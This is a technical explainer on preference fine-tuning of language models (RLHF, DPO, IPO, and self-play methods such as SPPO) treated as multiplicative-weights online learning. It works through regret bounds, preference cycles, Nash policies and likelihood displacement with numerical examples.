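# Preference fine-tuning as online learning with multiplicative weights

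## Multiplicative weights, regret and preference fine-tuning

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model. The model, which has already learned to predict text, writes several responses to a prompt. People or another model compare the responses in pairs and pick the better one in each pair. The developer then adjusts the model to make responses like the preferred ones more likely. Developers often repeat this for several rounds and usually add a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its earlier behaviour.

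The multiplicative weights update comes from online learning, an older field that studies a learner who repeatedly makes the same kind of decision and finds out after each round how well every option did. The learner assigns a probability to each option. After each round, it multiplies each probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the option's payoff, then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. If carried out exactly, one round of penalised fine-tuning changes a model's response probabilities by the same rule. Theorems about the update are therefore relevant to whether a model's behaviour settles when a developer repeatedly fine-tunes it on preferences, and what it settles on.

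### Learning from experts

A forecaster must predict a sequence of bits, one at a time, after hearing what N experts predict. If one expert never errs, but the forecaster does not know which, the forecaster can follow the majority of the remaining experts and remove every expert who gets a bit wrong. Each mistake by the forecaster removes at least half of the remaining experts, so the forecaster makes at most log₂ N mistakes, or nine for a thousand experts. The scheme fails once every expert has erred, because no experts remain.

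Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, reduced the weight of experts who made mistakes instead of discarding them. Each of the N experts starts with weight one, the forecaster follows the weighted vote, and each mistake multiplies an expert's weight by a fixed factor below one. If the best expert makes m mistakes, the weighted vote makes at most a constant times (log N + m) mistakes on any sequence.

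Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting*, extended the rule from right and wrong predictions to any bounded losses and named the algorithm Hedge. Their illustration is a gambler who splits a fixed stake among his friends before every race. He hopes to end the season nearly as well off as if he had given everything to the luckiest friend from the start. They wrote the rule in terms of losses, but payoffs suit fine-tuning better. With K options, probabilities pₜ(i) in round t and payoffs uₜ(i) between 0 and 1, the update is

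pₜ₊₁(i) = pₜ(i) · exp(η · uₜ(i)) / Zₜ,

where Zₜ rescales the probabilities to sum to one and η, the step size, sets how strongly the learner reacts. Take three options at one third each, payoffs of 1, 0.5 and 0, and η = 1. The factors are 2.72, 1.65 and 1, and the new probabilities come out at about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. Adding the same constant to every payoff changes nothing, since the rescaling cancels it.

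Such a learner is measured by its regret, which is the total payoff of the best single option in hindsight minus the learner's total payoff. For Hedge, regret after T rounds is at most √(T · ln K / 2). The proof here follows Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*. Let U(i, t) be the total payoff of option i up to round t, and let W(t) be the sum of exp(η · U(i, t)) over all options. With equal starting probabilities, W(0) = K. The proof bounds ln(W(T)/W(0)) from above and below.

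- From below: a sum of positive terms is at least as large as its largest term, so ln(W(T)/W(0)) ≥ η · (payoff of the best option) − ln K.
- From above: W(t)/W(t−1) is the average of exp(η · uₜ(i)) under the learner's current probabilities. Hoeffding's lemma states that for a random quantity confined to a range of one, the logarithm of such an average is at most η times the mean plus η²/8. The mean is exactly what the learner earns in round t. Summing over T rounds gives ln(W(T)/W(0)) ≤ η · (learner's payoff) + η²T/8.

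Combining the two and dividing by η gives regret ≤ ln K/η + ηT/8. A small step size makes the first term larger, because the learner takes too long to find the good option, and a large step size makes the second term larger. Choosing η = √(8 ln K / T) makes the terms equal and gives the bound. For three options and 1,000 rounds, the regret is at most 23.4, or 0.023 per round. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that no method can improve on this bound in general. They also show that a learner who does not know T in advance can shrink the step size over time, which roughly doubles the bound.

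The proof does not depend on where the payoffs come from, so an opponent may even choose them after seeing the learner's probabilities. This generality is necessary for fine-tuning because the payoff of a response can depend on the model's current behavior.

The number of options is more of a worry. A response of 100 tokens (the word fragments in which models write) from a vocabulary of 50,000 is one of 50,000¹⁰⁰ possibilities. Although ln K is only about 1,082, the bound on regret per round takes more than 200,000 rounds to drop below 0.05. Freund and Schapire also allow unequal starting weights, which can shorten this. The bound on regret against one particular option then uses the logarithm of one over that option's starting probability instead of ln K. If a model already gives some response one time in a thousand, about 1,400 rounds are enough for the same guarantee against that response.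 The guarantee is therefore strongest for responses that the model was already fairly likely to give, and it doesn't cover a response with a starting probability of zero.

Freund and Schapire connected Hedge to games early, using rock-paper-scissors as an example. They showed that using Hedge to play any such game repeatedly does nearly as well on average as the optimal mixed strategy. Two years later, their *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999) used the update to give a new, simple proof of the min-max theorem, the basic result on two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The survey *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* describes the rule as a soft version of fictitious play, an older procedure in which each player chooses the single best reply to the opponent's past moves.

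### Fine-tuning from comparisons

In fine-tuning, the options are responses. A policy, written π, is the set of probabilities with which a model gives each possible response to a prompt. For a fixed prompt, π is a probability distribution over the options, like the one Hedge uses. Most of the theory treats one prompt at a time.

The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two steps. The developer first fits a reward model, which assigns each response a score r, to a collection of pairwise comparisons. The fitting almost always relies on the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption from 1952 that preference depends only on the difference between two scores:

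P(y over y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of ln 9, about 2.2, gives 0.9. In the second step the developer trains the policy to earn a high average score, minus a penalty for moving away from some earlier policy. The penalty is a KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

KL(π, μ) = Σ π(y) · ln(π(y)/μ(y)).

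The penalty is zero when π and μ are equal and grows without limit as π moves its probability onto responses that μ hardly ever gives. If μ splits evenly between two responses and π splits 90–10, the penalty is 0.37. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) give two reasons for the penalty. The learned judgements are most accurate for responses like those in the training data, and the developer may want to stay near a policy already known to be safe.

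The earlier policy in the penalty can be either the policy at the start of the current round, which changes each round, or a fixed reference policy. This choice matters a great deal over many rounds. Below, η is the inverse of the weight on the penalty for leaving the current policy, and therefore the step size of the multiplicative weights update, while τ is the weight on the penalty for leaving a fixed reference policy. Many authors call either weight the temperature, but it is unrelated to the sampling temperature, which controls how random generated text is.

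The meaning of β varies between papers. Some use it for the weight on a KL penalty, including *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). Others use it for the inverse of that weight, so a large β means a weak penalty. Freund and Schapire use β for the base of the update, which is e^(−η) in the notation above, and Munos and colleagues use it for the proportions in a mixture of two policies.

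### Where a single score fails

The running example is a prompt with three responses, a, b and c. Judges prefer b to a with probability 0.9, c to b with probability 0.9, and a to c with probability 0.8. This is a preference cycle, because moving from each response to the one a majority prefers over it leads from a to b to c and back to a.

No set of scores fits these preferences. Since b is preferred to a with probability 0.9, b's score must be ln 9 higher than a's. For the same reason, c's score must be ln 9 higher than b's. The score of c is then 2 ln 9 higher than that of a, so c should beat a with probability 81/82, or almost 0.99, but the actual probability is 0.2.

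A developer can still fit a Bradley–Terry model to such data, but the result depends on how often each response appears in the data. Munos and colleagues prove that the best-fitting scores reproduce each response's average win probability against the policy that generated the comparisons. In the running example, if the three responses appear equally often, those averages are 0.47 for a, 0.50 for b and 0.53 for c, so c gets the highest score. If the data come from a policy that gives c 80% of the time and the others 10% each, the averages are 0.70, 0.22 and 0.51, so a gets the highest score. When repeated fine-tuning changes the policy, the old reward model becomes outdated and the developer has to fit a new one, which may well rank the responses differently. A model of the pairwise preferences themselves does not have this problem, at least with unlimited data, because the probability that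 people prefer b to a is the same whichever policy generated the two responses.

Bradley–Terry nevertheless remains the usual choice in RLHF, according to *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026). The paper adds that more elaborate reward models, including those with several dimensions of quality, mostly collapse into a single score before the final decision and so also rule out cycles. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) makes the same criticism of RLHF-style methods in general.

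### How consistent people produce a cycle

It might seem that cycles need muddled judges. They do not, and the reason has been familiar in the theory of voting for a very long time. Munos and colleagues give a population of three people, each with a perfectly consistent ranking of three responses:

| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | y₃ | y₁ | y₂ |
| 2 | y₂ | y₃ | y₁ |
| 3 | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |

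Persons 1 and 3 prefer y₁ to y₂, persons 2 and 3 prefer y₂ to y₃, and persons 1 and 2 prefer y₃ to y₁. Each preference has a two-thirds majority, and together the majority preferences form a cycle. A single language model can produce the same pattern. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that a model's pairwise choices may follow several coherent orderings, and that pooling the choices makes the model look inconsistent.

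Mixing people with fixed rankings can only produce a cycle of limited strength. Each person can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so the three probabilities sum to at most 2. In the table they sum to exactly 2. In the running example they sum to 2.6, so some of the judges must themselves be inconsistent. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes how this can happen when different attributes decide different comparisons. A judge might prefer b to a for accuracy, c to b for clarity, and a to c because c is far too long. The running example is exaggerated, but its strong margins make the dynamics easy to see.

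Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that a reward model can reproduce majority preferences if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. They then suppose that at least three labellers each rank n responses at random, with better responses tending to come higher, and show that the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. A cycle among mediocre responses may never matter if the model gives none of them. Their second result matters more. Under similar assumptions, the probability that a single response beats every other by majority goes to zero, though slowly, shrinking roughly like 1/√n with three labellers. Both results depend on the model of random rankings. People agree far more than that model allows on a factual question with one right answer, so we should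 expect a clear winner there.

### The preference game

For preferences that no score can represent, Munos and colleagues propose treating alignment as a game between two policies. Each player picks a policy, both policies answer the same prompt, and a player's payoff is its win rate, the probability that a judge prefers its response to the other's. A Nash policy, sometimes called the von Neumann winner, wins at least half the time against every other policy. Because the game is symmetric and any policy wins exactly half the time against itself, the min-max theorem guarantees that at least one Nash policy exists.

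It is convenient to subtract one half from every preference probability. If P is the matrix of probabilities, M = P − ½ holds the margins, and M is antisymmetric: whatever b gains against a, a loses against b. The win rate of π against π′ is then ½ + πᵀMπ′. In the running example the margins are:

| | against a | against b | against c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | −0.4 | +0.3 |
| b | +0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
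| c | −0.3 | +0.4 | 0 |

To find the Nash policy, write its probabilities as π(a), π(b) and π(c). No response may have a positive margin against it, or that response would beat it. The policy's margin against itself is zero, and this is the average of the three responses' margins, weighted by their probabilities. Numbers that are all zero or below can average zero only if every one with positive weight is zero. The policy must also use all three responses, because any policy that leaves one out loses to something. So all three margins vanish:

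- for a: −0.4 π(b) + 0.3 π(c) = 0
- for b: 0.4 π(a) − 0.4 π(c) = 0
- for c: −0.3 π(a) + 0.4 π(b) = 0

The second equation gives π(a) = π(c), and the third gives π(b) = ¾ π(a). Since the three probabilities sum to one, the unique Nash policy is (4/11, 3/11, 4/11). For any cycle of three, a shortcut is to give each response a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. Here those margins are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.4. Response b gets the lowest probability because the margin between a and c is the smallest.

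This policy has full support, meaning that it gives every response a positive probability. In larger games, a Nash policy may give many responses zero probability. Liu and colleagues show that a Nash policy mixes responses exactly when no single response beats all the others by majority, and that it then mixes at least three if there are no ties.

Munos and colleagues argue that such mixtures reflect a divided public better than a single winning response does. In their example, three types of people, in almost equal numbers, produce a weak cycle among three responses. If the first type is slightly rarer than the others, maximising a Bradley–Terry score produces a policy that always gives y₁. If it is slightly more common, the policy always gives y₂. The Nash policy gives each response a probability close to one third, and these probabilities change smoothly with the population. The comparison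 assumes that the developer maximises the score without a KL penalty, which would soften the jump from y₁ to y₂. The Nash policy is guaranteed only that no other policy is preferred to it more than half the time, and a model that gives conflicting answers at random may still not serve a divided public well.

Average reward and win rate can favour different policies even when preferences contain no cycle, and a KL penalty can cause this. Suppose three responses fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, with scores 0, ln 9 and ln 2. If any policy is allowed, always giving the second response is best for both average score and win rate. But if the policy must give the first response twice as often as the second, the highest average score comes from giving the first two-thirds of the time and the second one-third. A policy that always gives the third response, which the constraint also allows, beats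 this one with probability 50/99. Munos and colleagues, who give this example, point out that a KL penalty acts as a soft constraint of the same kind.

### Distance from a Nash policy, and two ways to reach one

The duality gap measures how far a policy is from being a Nash policy. In the form Chen and colleagues use, it adds up what each of the two players could gain by switching to the best reply. The game is symmetric, so the two gains are equal, and the gap is twice the largest margin by which any response beats the policy. In the running example, a policy that always gives a loses to b by 0.4, so its gap is 0.8. The gap is also 0.8 for always giving b, and 0.6 for always giving c. The uniform policy has a gap of only about 0.07, because its worst opponent, c, beats it by one thirtieth. The gap is zero at (4/11, 3/11, 4/11).

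A training procedure produces a sequence of policies, and theorems about it may apply to either the average iterate (the equal mixture of all the policies) or the last iterate (the final policy). These can differ greatly. Suppose eleven rounds of training on the running example produce four policies that always give a, three that always give b and four that always give c. Their average is the Nash policy, which has a gap of zero, but each of the eleven policies loses to some response at least 80% of the time.

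Regret is summed over many rounds, so in games low regret gives a guarantee about the average iterate. When a policy trained by multiplicative weights plays against itself, the average approaches a Nash policy, but the last iterate, which developers normally ship, may keep circling around it. Using the average means storing the model from every round and picking one at random for each response, which both Munos and colleagues and Chen and colleagues consider too resource-intensive for large language models. Averaging the models' parameters takes far fewer resources, but it produces a different policy, to which the theorem does not apply.

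## One round of fine-tuning as one multiplicative-weights step

A developer starts a round with a policy πₜ and a fixed payoff r(y) for every response y, such as the score from a reward model. The aim is to find the policy π that maximises

Σ π(y) · r(y) − (1/η) · KL(π, πₜ).

This problem has an exact solution. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, give a short proof:

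1. Multiply everything by η, which does not move the maximum, and write out the KL divergence. The objective becomes Σ π(y) · [η · r(y) − ln(π(y)/πₜ(y))].
2. Since η · r(y) is the logarithm of exp(η · r(y)), the bracket is a single logarithm, and the objective is Σ π(y) · ln[πₜ(y) · exp(η · r(y)) / π(y)].
3. Let Z be the sum of πₜ(y) · exp(η · r(y)) over all responses, and let π*(y) = πₜ(y) · exp(η · r(y)) / Z. These probabilities sum to one. Putting Z · π*(y) into the numerator turns the objective into ln Z − KL(π, π*).
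4. Z does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*. The maximum is therefore at π* and nowhere else.

One round of fine-tuning multiplies the old policy's probability of each response y by exp(η · r(y)), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. This is the Hedge update with step size η equal to the inverse of the penalty weight, so a heavier penalty gives a smaller step.

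If the payoffs stay the same, the factors from successive rounds multiply, so ten rounds with a penalty weight of 1 end at the same policy as one round with a weight of 0.1. A penalty for leaving the current policy limits how far the model moves in each round, but not in total.

*COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024) describes the same step with the prox operator, a tool from optimisation theory. Given a starting point z and a direction g, the operator returns the point z′ that maximises ⟨g, z′⟩ − D(z′, z), where ⟨g, z′⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries and D measures distance. If D is half the squared straight-line distance, the result is an ordinary gradient step, moved back into the allowed set if it lands outside. If D is the KL divergence, the result is a multiplicative-weights step, and one round of fine-tuning is Prox(πₜ, ηr). A game-theory algorithm made up of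 prox steps can therefore use existing fine-tuning methods to carry them out.

### IPO: the payoff is a win rate

The derivation works for any payoff that stays fixed during the round. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which uses a response's win rate against the sampling policy μ as its payoff, where μ generated the responses for comparison. This payoff needs no Bradley–Terry assumption. When μ is the current policy, one exact round of IPO is one round of Hedge in the preference game, played against the model itself.

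In the running example, let the model start at (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). Subtracting one half from every win rate changes nothing, so the margins can serve as payoffs:

- for a: −0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 = −0.11
- for b: 0.4 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.3 = −0.04
- for c: −0.3 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.14

With η = 1, the factors are 0.896, 0.961 and 1.150, and the new policy is about (0.178, 0.478, 0.343). It wins 50.9% of comparisons with the old policy. An exact round never wins less than 50%, because leaving the policy unchanged is always an option, with zero margin and zero penalty. In a preference cycle, though, a new policy can beat the previous one without getting closer to a Nash policy.

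IPO does not require anyone to estimate these win rates. For any policy π, define

h(y, y′) = ln[π(y)/π(y′)] − ln[πₜ(y)/πₜ(y′)],

the change in the log-ratio of two responses since the start of the round. By the closed form, h(y, y′) should equal η times the difference between the win rates of y and y′. The IPO loss is the average, over pairs of a preferred response y₊ and a rejected response y₋, of

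(h(y₊, y₋) − η/2)².

The target η/2 is the same for every pair, even though judges prefer some responses much more strongly than others. The loss reflects the strength of a preference through disagreement between labels. If judges choose the first of two responses 90% of the time, the loss is 0.9 · (h − η/2)² + 0.1 · (h + η/2)². Its minimum is at h = 0.4η, exactly η times the difference in win rates. With more responses, different pairs favor conflicting values of h, and the minimum is a compromise between them. In the running example, judges prefer b to a nine times out of ten, but h(b, a) is only 0.07 because it also depends on the results of a and b against c.

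The policy that generates the comparisons, μ, can differ from the policy in the penalty. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) show in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that IPO then multiplies the penalty's policy by the exponential of η times the win rates against μ. A developer who reuses an old dataset is therefore using win rates against whichever model wrote the old responses. The choice of μ can change which response IPO favors most. Suppose response A beats both B and C with probability 0.51, and B beats C with probability 0.99. If μ samples all three equally often, their win rates are 0.51, 0.66 and 0.33, and IPO raises B most, although a majority prefers A. Chen, He and colleagues prove that every fixed sampling policy fails in this way for some set of preferences. This failure cannot happen when preferences are strongly transitive, meaning that the responses can be ordered so that preferences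 never weaken as responses lie further apart. Bradley–Terry preferences all have this property.

### DPO: the same step through fitted scores

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, replaces the two steps of RLHF with one. The closed form gives the best policy for any scores. Rafailov and colleagues turn it round, so that it gives the scores for which a policy is best:

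r(y) = (1/η) · ln[π(y)/πₜ(y)] + (1/η) · ln Z.

No one can compute Z for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. But under the Bradley–Terry model only differences between scores matter, and Z cancels. The probability that judges prefer y to y′ becomes σ(h(y, y′)/η), with h as in IPO. Fitting this to the data by maximum likelihood gives the DPO loss, the average of

−ln σ(h(y₊, y₋)/η).

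Training on this loss uses no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It weights each pair by how badly the current policy orders it, so pairs that the policy already orders correctly by a wide margin have little effect.

DPO still takes a multiplicative-weights step when preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that DPO finds the same policy as RLHF with the best-fitting scores, provided those scores exist and are finite. In the running example with η = 1, the best-fitting scores for data from (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) are about −0.47, −0.17 and 0.60. These are roughly four times the IPO payoffs, because σ(z) is close to ½ + z/4 for small z. At the same penalty weight, DPO therefore moves about as far as IPO would with four times the step size.

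| One exact round from (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO, η = 1 | 0.178 | 0.478 | 0.343 |
| IPO, η = 1, all responses sampled equally often | 0.193 | 0.498 | 0.309 |
| IPO, η = 10 | 0.041 | 0.207 | 0.752 |
| DPO, η = 1 | 0.115 | 0.386 | 0.499 |

The two methods differ much more when preferences are extreme. Take two responses that the model gives equally often, with a penalty weight of 1. If judges prefer the first with probability 0.9, DPO gives it probability 0.9 and IPO gives it 0.60. At 0.99, DPO gives it 0.99 and IPO 0.62. If judges always prefer the first, no finite difference in scores can represent this, and DPO gives the second response probability zero. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that this happens whatever the penalty weight, since any fixed multiple of an infinite score difference is infinite. IPO still gives the first response probability 0.62,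 and raising the penalty weight to 10 lowers this to 0.51.

Unanimous preferences are common in datasets, even though they may be rare among people. If each judge has a 0.8 probability of choosing the better response, three independent judges all choose it 51% of the time, and many datasets have only one judgement per pair. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested the effect of unanimous preferences using three responses in a consistent order, with each pair compared once. They trained a table of three scores for 18,000 steps. At every penalty weight they tried, DPO converged to always giving the top response, while IPO stayed near its starting point when the penalty was heavy. They suggest that RLHF with a separate reward model has less of this problem because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite.

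The infinite scores come from the loss, not from the multiplicative-weights step. Hedge's regret bound assumes that payoffs lie in a bounded range, which is always true of win rates but may not be true of fitted scores.

The step sizes that developers use are large. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 1.5 billion parameters for *COMAL*, the best penalty weights were 0.01 for DPO and between 0.002 and 0.01 for IPO. These correspond to step sizes of 100 to 500. With η = 100, an exact round of IPO on the running example would give c all but about one 40-millionth of the probability.

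### From a table to a neural network

The closed form assumes that the developer can set the probability of each response separately, as in a table, and that training finds the exact maximum, but neither is true of a language model.

The data cover only some responses. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example with three responses and a uniform starting policy, where the dataset compares only the first two. The IPO loss then fixes the ratio between those two but does not depend on the third response, whose probability could end up at 0.01 or 0.98. The loss therefore has infinitely many solutions, unlike the closed form, which has one, and the path of training determines which solution the model reaches. Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the model that generated the data as the reference policy. If that model is unavailable, they first train the reference on the preferred responses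 to reduce its mismatch with that model.

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, separate the errors due to limited data, a model too small to represent the best scores, and preferences that no scores fit. The second error shrinks as the model grows, but no amount of data or capacity removes the third. They measure the third by adding the log-odds of the preferences around each triangle of responses. The sum is zero for every triangle exactly when the Bradley–Terry model holds. In the running example it is ln 9 + ln 9 + ln 4, or about 5.8. The sum can also differ from zero when there is no cycle. If judges prefer a to b, b to c and a to c, each with probability 0.6, the order is consistent, but Bradley–Terry scores that fit the first two preferences imply 0.69 for the third.

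The number and kind of training steps also matter. Suppose a table stores a score θ(y) for each response and the policy is proportional to exp(θ(y)). The exact update adds η · r(y) to each score. Ordinary gradient ascent on the average payoff adds a multiple of π(y) · (r(y) − r̄), where r̄ is the policy's average payoff. In the running example r̄ is zero, so a step of size one adds −0.022, −0.020 and 0.042, while the exact update adds −0.11, −0.04 and 0.14. The scores of a and b fall by almost the same amount under gradient ascent, although a's payoff was nearly three times as bad. A good response that the model gives one time in a thousand gets a thousandth of the increase it would get under multiplicative weights, so the model learns rare good behaviour much more slowly.

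The natural policy gradient removes this factor because it measures the size of a step by the KL divergence between the old and new policies, not by how much the stored numbers change. For a policy stored as a table, it reproduces the multiplicative-weights update. Enough ordinary gradient steps on the penalised objective would produce the same update, but developers usually stop earlier, so the exact formula need not hold for the resulting model. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that stopping once the model has moved a certain KL distance acts as an implicit penalty, and that in practice an explicit penalty often adds little to it.

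The hardest difference to remove is that all responses share the same weights, so raising the probability of one response changes the probabilities of others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) studies what the penalised objective leads to when the penalty is heavy. For RLHF with accurate scores, the best achievable policy is one natural-gradient step away from the current weights. This is the closest the network can come to a multiplicative-weights step. Among the changes in log-probability that its weights allow, the network makes those closest to η · r(y), up to a constant, with responses that the model gives often counting for more in the fit.

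DPO has no such guarantee. In an example by Gopalan and colleagues, three responses have rewards 2, 3 and 1, and the model has a single adjustable number θ. Its probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so they are equal at the starting point, θ = 0. The second response is best, so θ should fall. But suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first response and the third. Judges prefer the first, and the model can fit this only by raising θ, which lowers the probability of the best response. With η = 0.1, θ ends near 0.1, the probability of the best response falls from 0.333 to 0.301, and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.97. RLHF, adjusting the same number, moves θ to about −0.05 and raises the average reward to 2.02. DPO's failure here occurs even with unlimited data, true Bradley–Terry preferences and perfect optimisation. If most comparisons are between the first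 two responses instead, DPO moves θ in the right direction. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) has a related example in which DPO does not move the policy at all.

A toy model with one parameter exaggerates the problem because a network with billions of parameters has far more freedom. But Gopalan and colleagues still found a large effect when they added auxiliary variables to DPO to compensate for what the weights cannot represent. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on a general preference dataset and tested it on exam questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after ordinary DPO and 39.3% after DPO with the auxiliary variables.

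### When preferred responses become less likely

The DPO loss depends on the two responses' probabilities only through their ratio, so it can fall while both become less likely. If the preferred response goes from 0.2 to 0.1 and the rejected one from 0.2 to 0.01, the ratio improves tenfold and 0.29 of the probability moves to other responses. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) observes that pushing down the rejected response is enough to reduce the loss, whatever happens to the preferred one, and that when both fall, the probability moves towards responses outside the dataset. A theorem in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that other, non-preferred responses can gain probability in a single gradient step, especially those that were already likely.

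Multiplicative weights can lower the probability of the preferred response in a pair. In the running example, judges prefer b to a nine times out of ten, yet the exact IPO step lowers the probability of both because both do worse than average against the current policy. The exact step cannot lower the probability of the response with the highest payoff or reduce the policy's average payoff.

Shared weights can cause that. In experiments reported in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one step on a single pair made the preferred response and others similar in meaning more likely, made the rejected response less likely, and hardly affected unrelated responses. On larger datasets these effects on other responses interact, and the paper suggests them as a possible cause of displacement. This fits earlier findings, reviewed in *A Zeroth-Order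 Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), that pairs of very similar responses contribute most to displacement. That paper also notes that DPO tends to harm performance in mathematics and reasoning, where only a few responses are correct.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, offer another explanation, based on the penalty. They prove that the DPO loss can also be derived from a different objective, whose penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. If some response outside the dataset scores at least as high as those inside, every best policy for this second objective cuts the probability of each response in the dataset, including preferred ones, to at most 1/e (about 37%) of its earlier value. A dataset often has only two responses per prompt, so a better one almost certainly exists outside it. The proof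 does not establish whether training will find one of these best policies.

Pipano and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, using a penalty weight of 0.01 and four passes through the data. Of the preferred summaries that became less likely in the first pass, 99.63% kept falling in each of the next three. They then used GPT-4 to compare the trained model's summaries of held-out posts with the original model's, and the trained model won 51.8% of the time after one pass, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, an exact step only shifts probability towards responses with higher scores, so the new policy should win at least half the time. GPT-4's judgments may differ from the training labels, which would account for some of the shortfall, but the steady decline with more training looks like overfitting to the pairs. When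 they replaced the KL divergence with a measure that strengthens the penalty on a response as its probability falls, only 4.21% of the falling summaries kept falling, and the model still won 51.0% of the time after four passes.

### The same formula as Bayesian updating

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the closed form as a Bayesian update. The old policy is a prior distribution over responses, exp(η · r(y)) is the evidence for each response, and the new policy is the posterior. The penalty weight sets how much the evidence counts. Step 3 of the derivation above rewrote the objective as a constant minus KL(π, π*), so fine-tuning minimises the KL divergence from this posterior, a procedure known as variational inference.

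This reading explains why the penalty belongs in the objective. The penalty makes the target a distribution that keeps much of the original model's range. Without it, the best policy always gives the single highest-scoring response, even if the scores are perfect. Korbak and colleagues also use the Bayesian view to separate defining the target distribution from approximating it. For example, a developer who wants a model never to swear can define the target as the old policy with every response containing a swear word removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. The developer can then approximate that target by fine-tuning, or by discarding unacceptable responses as the model generates them. If the model behaves badly, the developer can ask whether the target was wrong or the approximation was poor. The likelihood displacement measured by Pipano and colleagues looks more like a poor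 approximation.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account is little help in choosing training settings. They also say it does not yet explain why average reward in earlier RLHF experiments rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The closed form does imply this relationship for small steps. If V is the variance of the payoffs under the old policy, the average payoff rises by about ηV and the KL divergence is about η²V/2, so the gain is about √(2V) times the square root of the divergence. In the running example, V is 0.0091, and the approximation gives a gain of 0.0091, compared with an exact gain of 0.0093. It is less clear whether this explains the pattern over a long training run.

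For a single round, the Bayesian and online-learning readings describe the same calculation, but they differ over several rounds. Bayesian updating normally concerns a fixed fact, so the posterior tends to settle as evidence accumulates. In the preference game, the evidence for a response depends on the model's current policy. Response c has a margin of +0.14 against the policy (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), but −0.3 against a policy that always gives a. The Bayesian reading doesn't naturally accommodate evidence that changes sign because the posterior moved, but online learning does, since its regret bound allows payoffs that depend on the learner's own choices.

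## Repeated self-play: SPO, SPPO and INPO

Hedge's regret bound also applies to a model that plays the preference game against itself. In each round, the current model writes several responses to each prompt, a judge compares them, and the developer fine-tunes the model towards the responses that won more often. Three methods from 2024, SPO, SPPO and INPO, work this way.

### Why one model can play both sides

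The older way to find a Nash policy is to have two learners each run a low-regret algorithm, such as Hedge, against the other. Their average strategies approach an equilibrium. With language models, this would mean keeping two large models in memory and training them against each other, which tends to be unstable.

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the second model is unnecessary. The game is symmetric, so a response earns the same payoff whichever learner gives it. If both learners start from the same policy, they therefore make the same update and remain identical in every round. A developer can train one model and have it write both responses in every comparison.

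The link between regret and the duality gap is then short:

1. In round t, the payoff of response y is its margin against the current policy, (Mπₜ)(y).
2. The policy's own payoff is πₜᵀMπₜ, its margin against itself, which is always zero.
3. Regret is therefore just the total payoff of the best single response, which is the largest entry of Mπ₁ + … + MπT.
4. That sum equals T · Mπ̄, where π̄ is the average iterate. Regret divided by T is therefore the largest margin by which any response beats π̄.

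The duality gap is twice that margin, so the gap of the average policy equals twice the regret divided by the number of rounds. Any upper bound on regret therefore also bounds the gap. The argument doesn't depend on using Hedge, and Swamy and colleagues state their theorem for every low-regret algorithm.

### How many rounds the guarantee needs

Let D be the KL divergence, in nats (using natural logarithms), of a challenger from the starting policy. The challenger can be a single response or a whole policy. Hedge's regret against it is at most D/η + ηT/8. With the best step size, the challenger's margin over the average policy is therefore at most √(D/2T). A duality gap of 0.1 allows a margin of 0.05, which takes 200 · D rounds. The best step size is then 0.2, whatever D is.

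| Challenger | D (nats) | Rounds until its margin is at most 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| A kind of response that makes up 1% of the starting model's output | 4.6 | about 920 |
| A single response that the starting model gives once in 22,000 attempts | 10 | 2,000 |
| Any 100-token response, from a uniform start with a vocabulary of 100,000 | 1,151 | about 230,000 |

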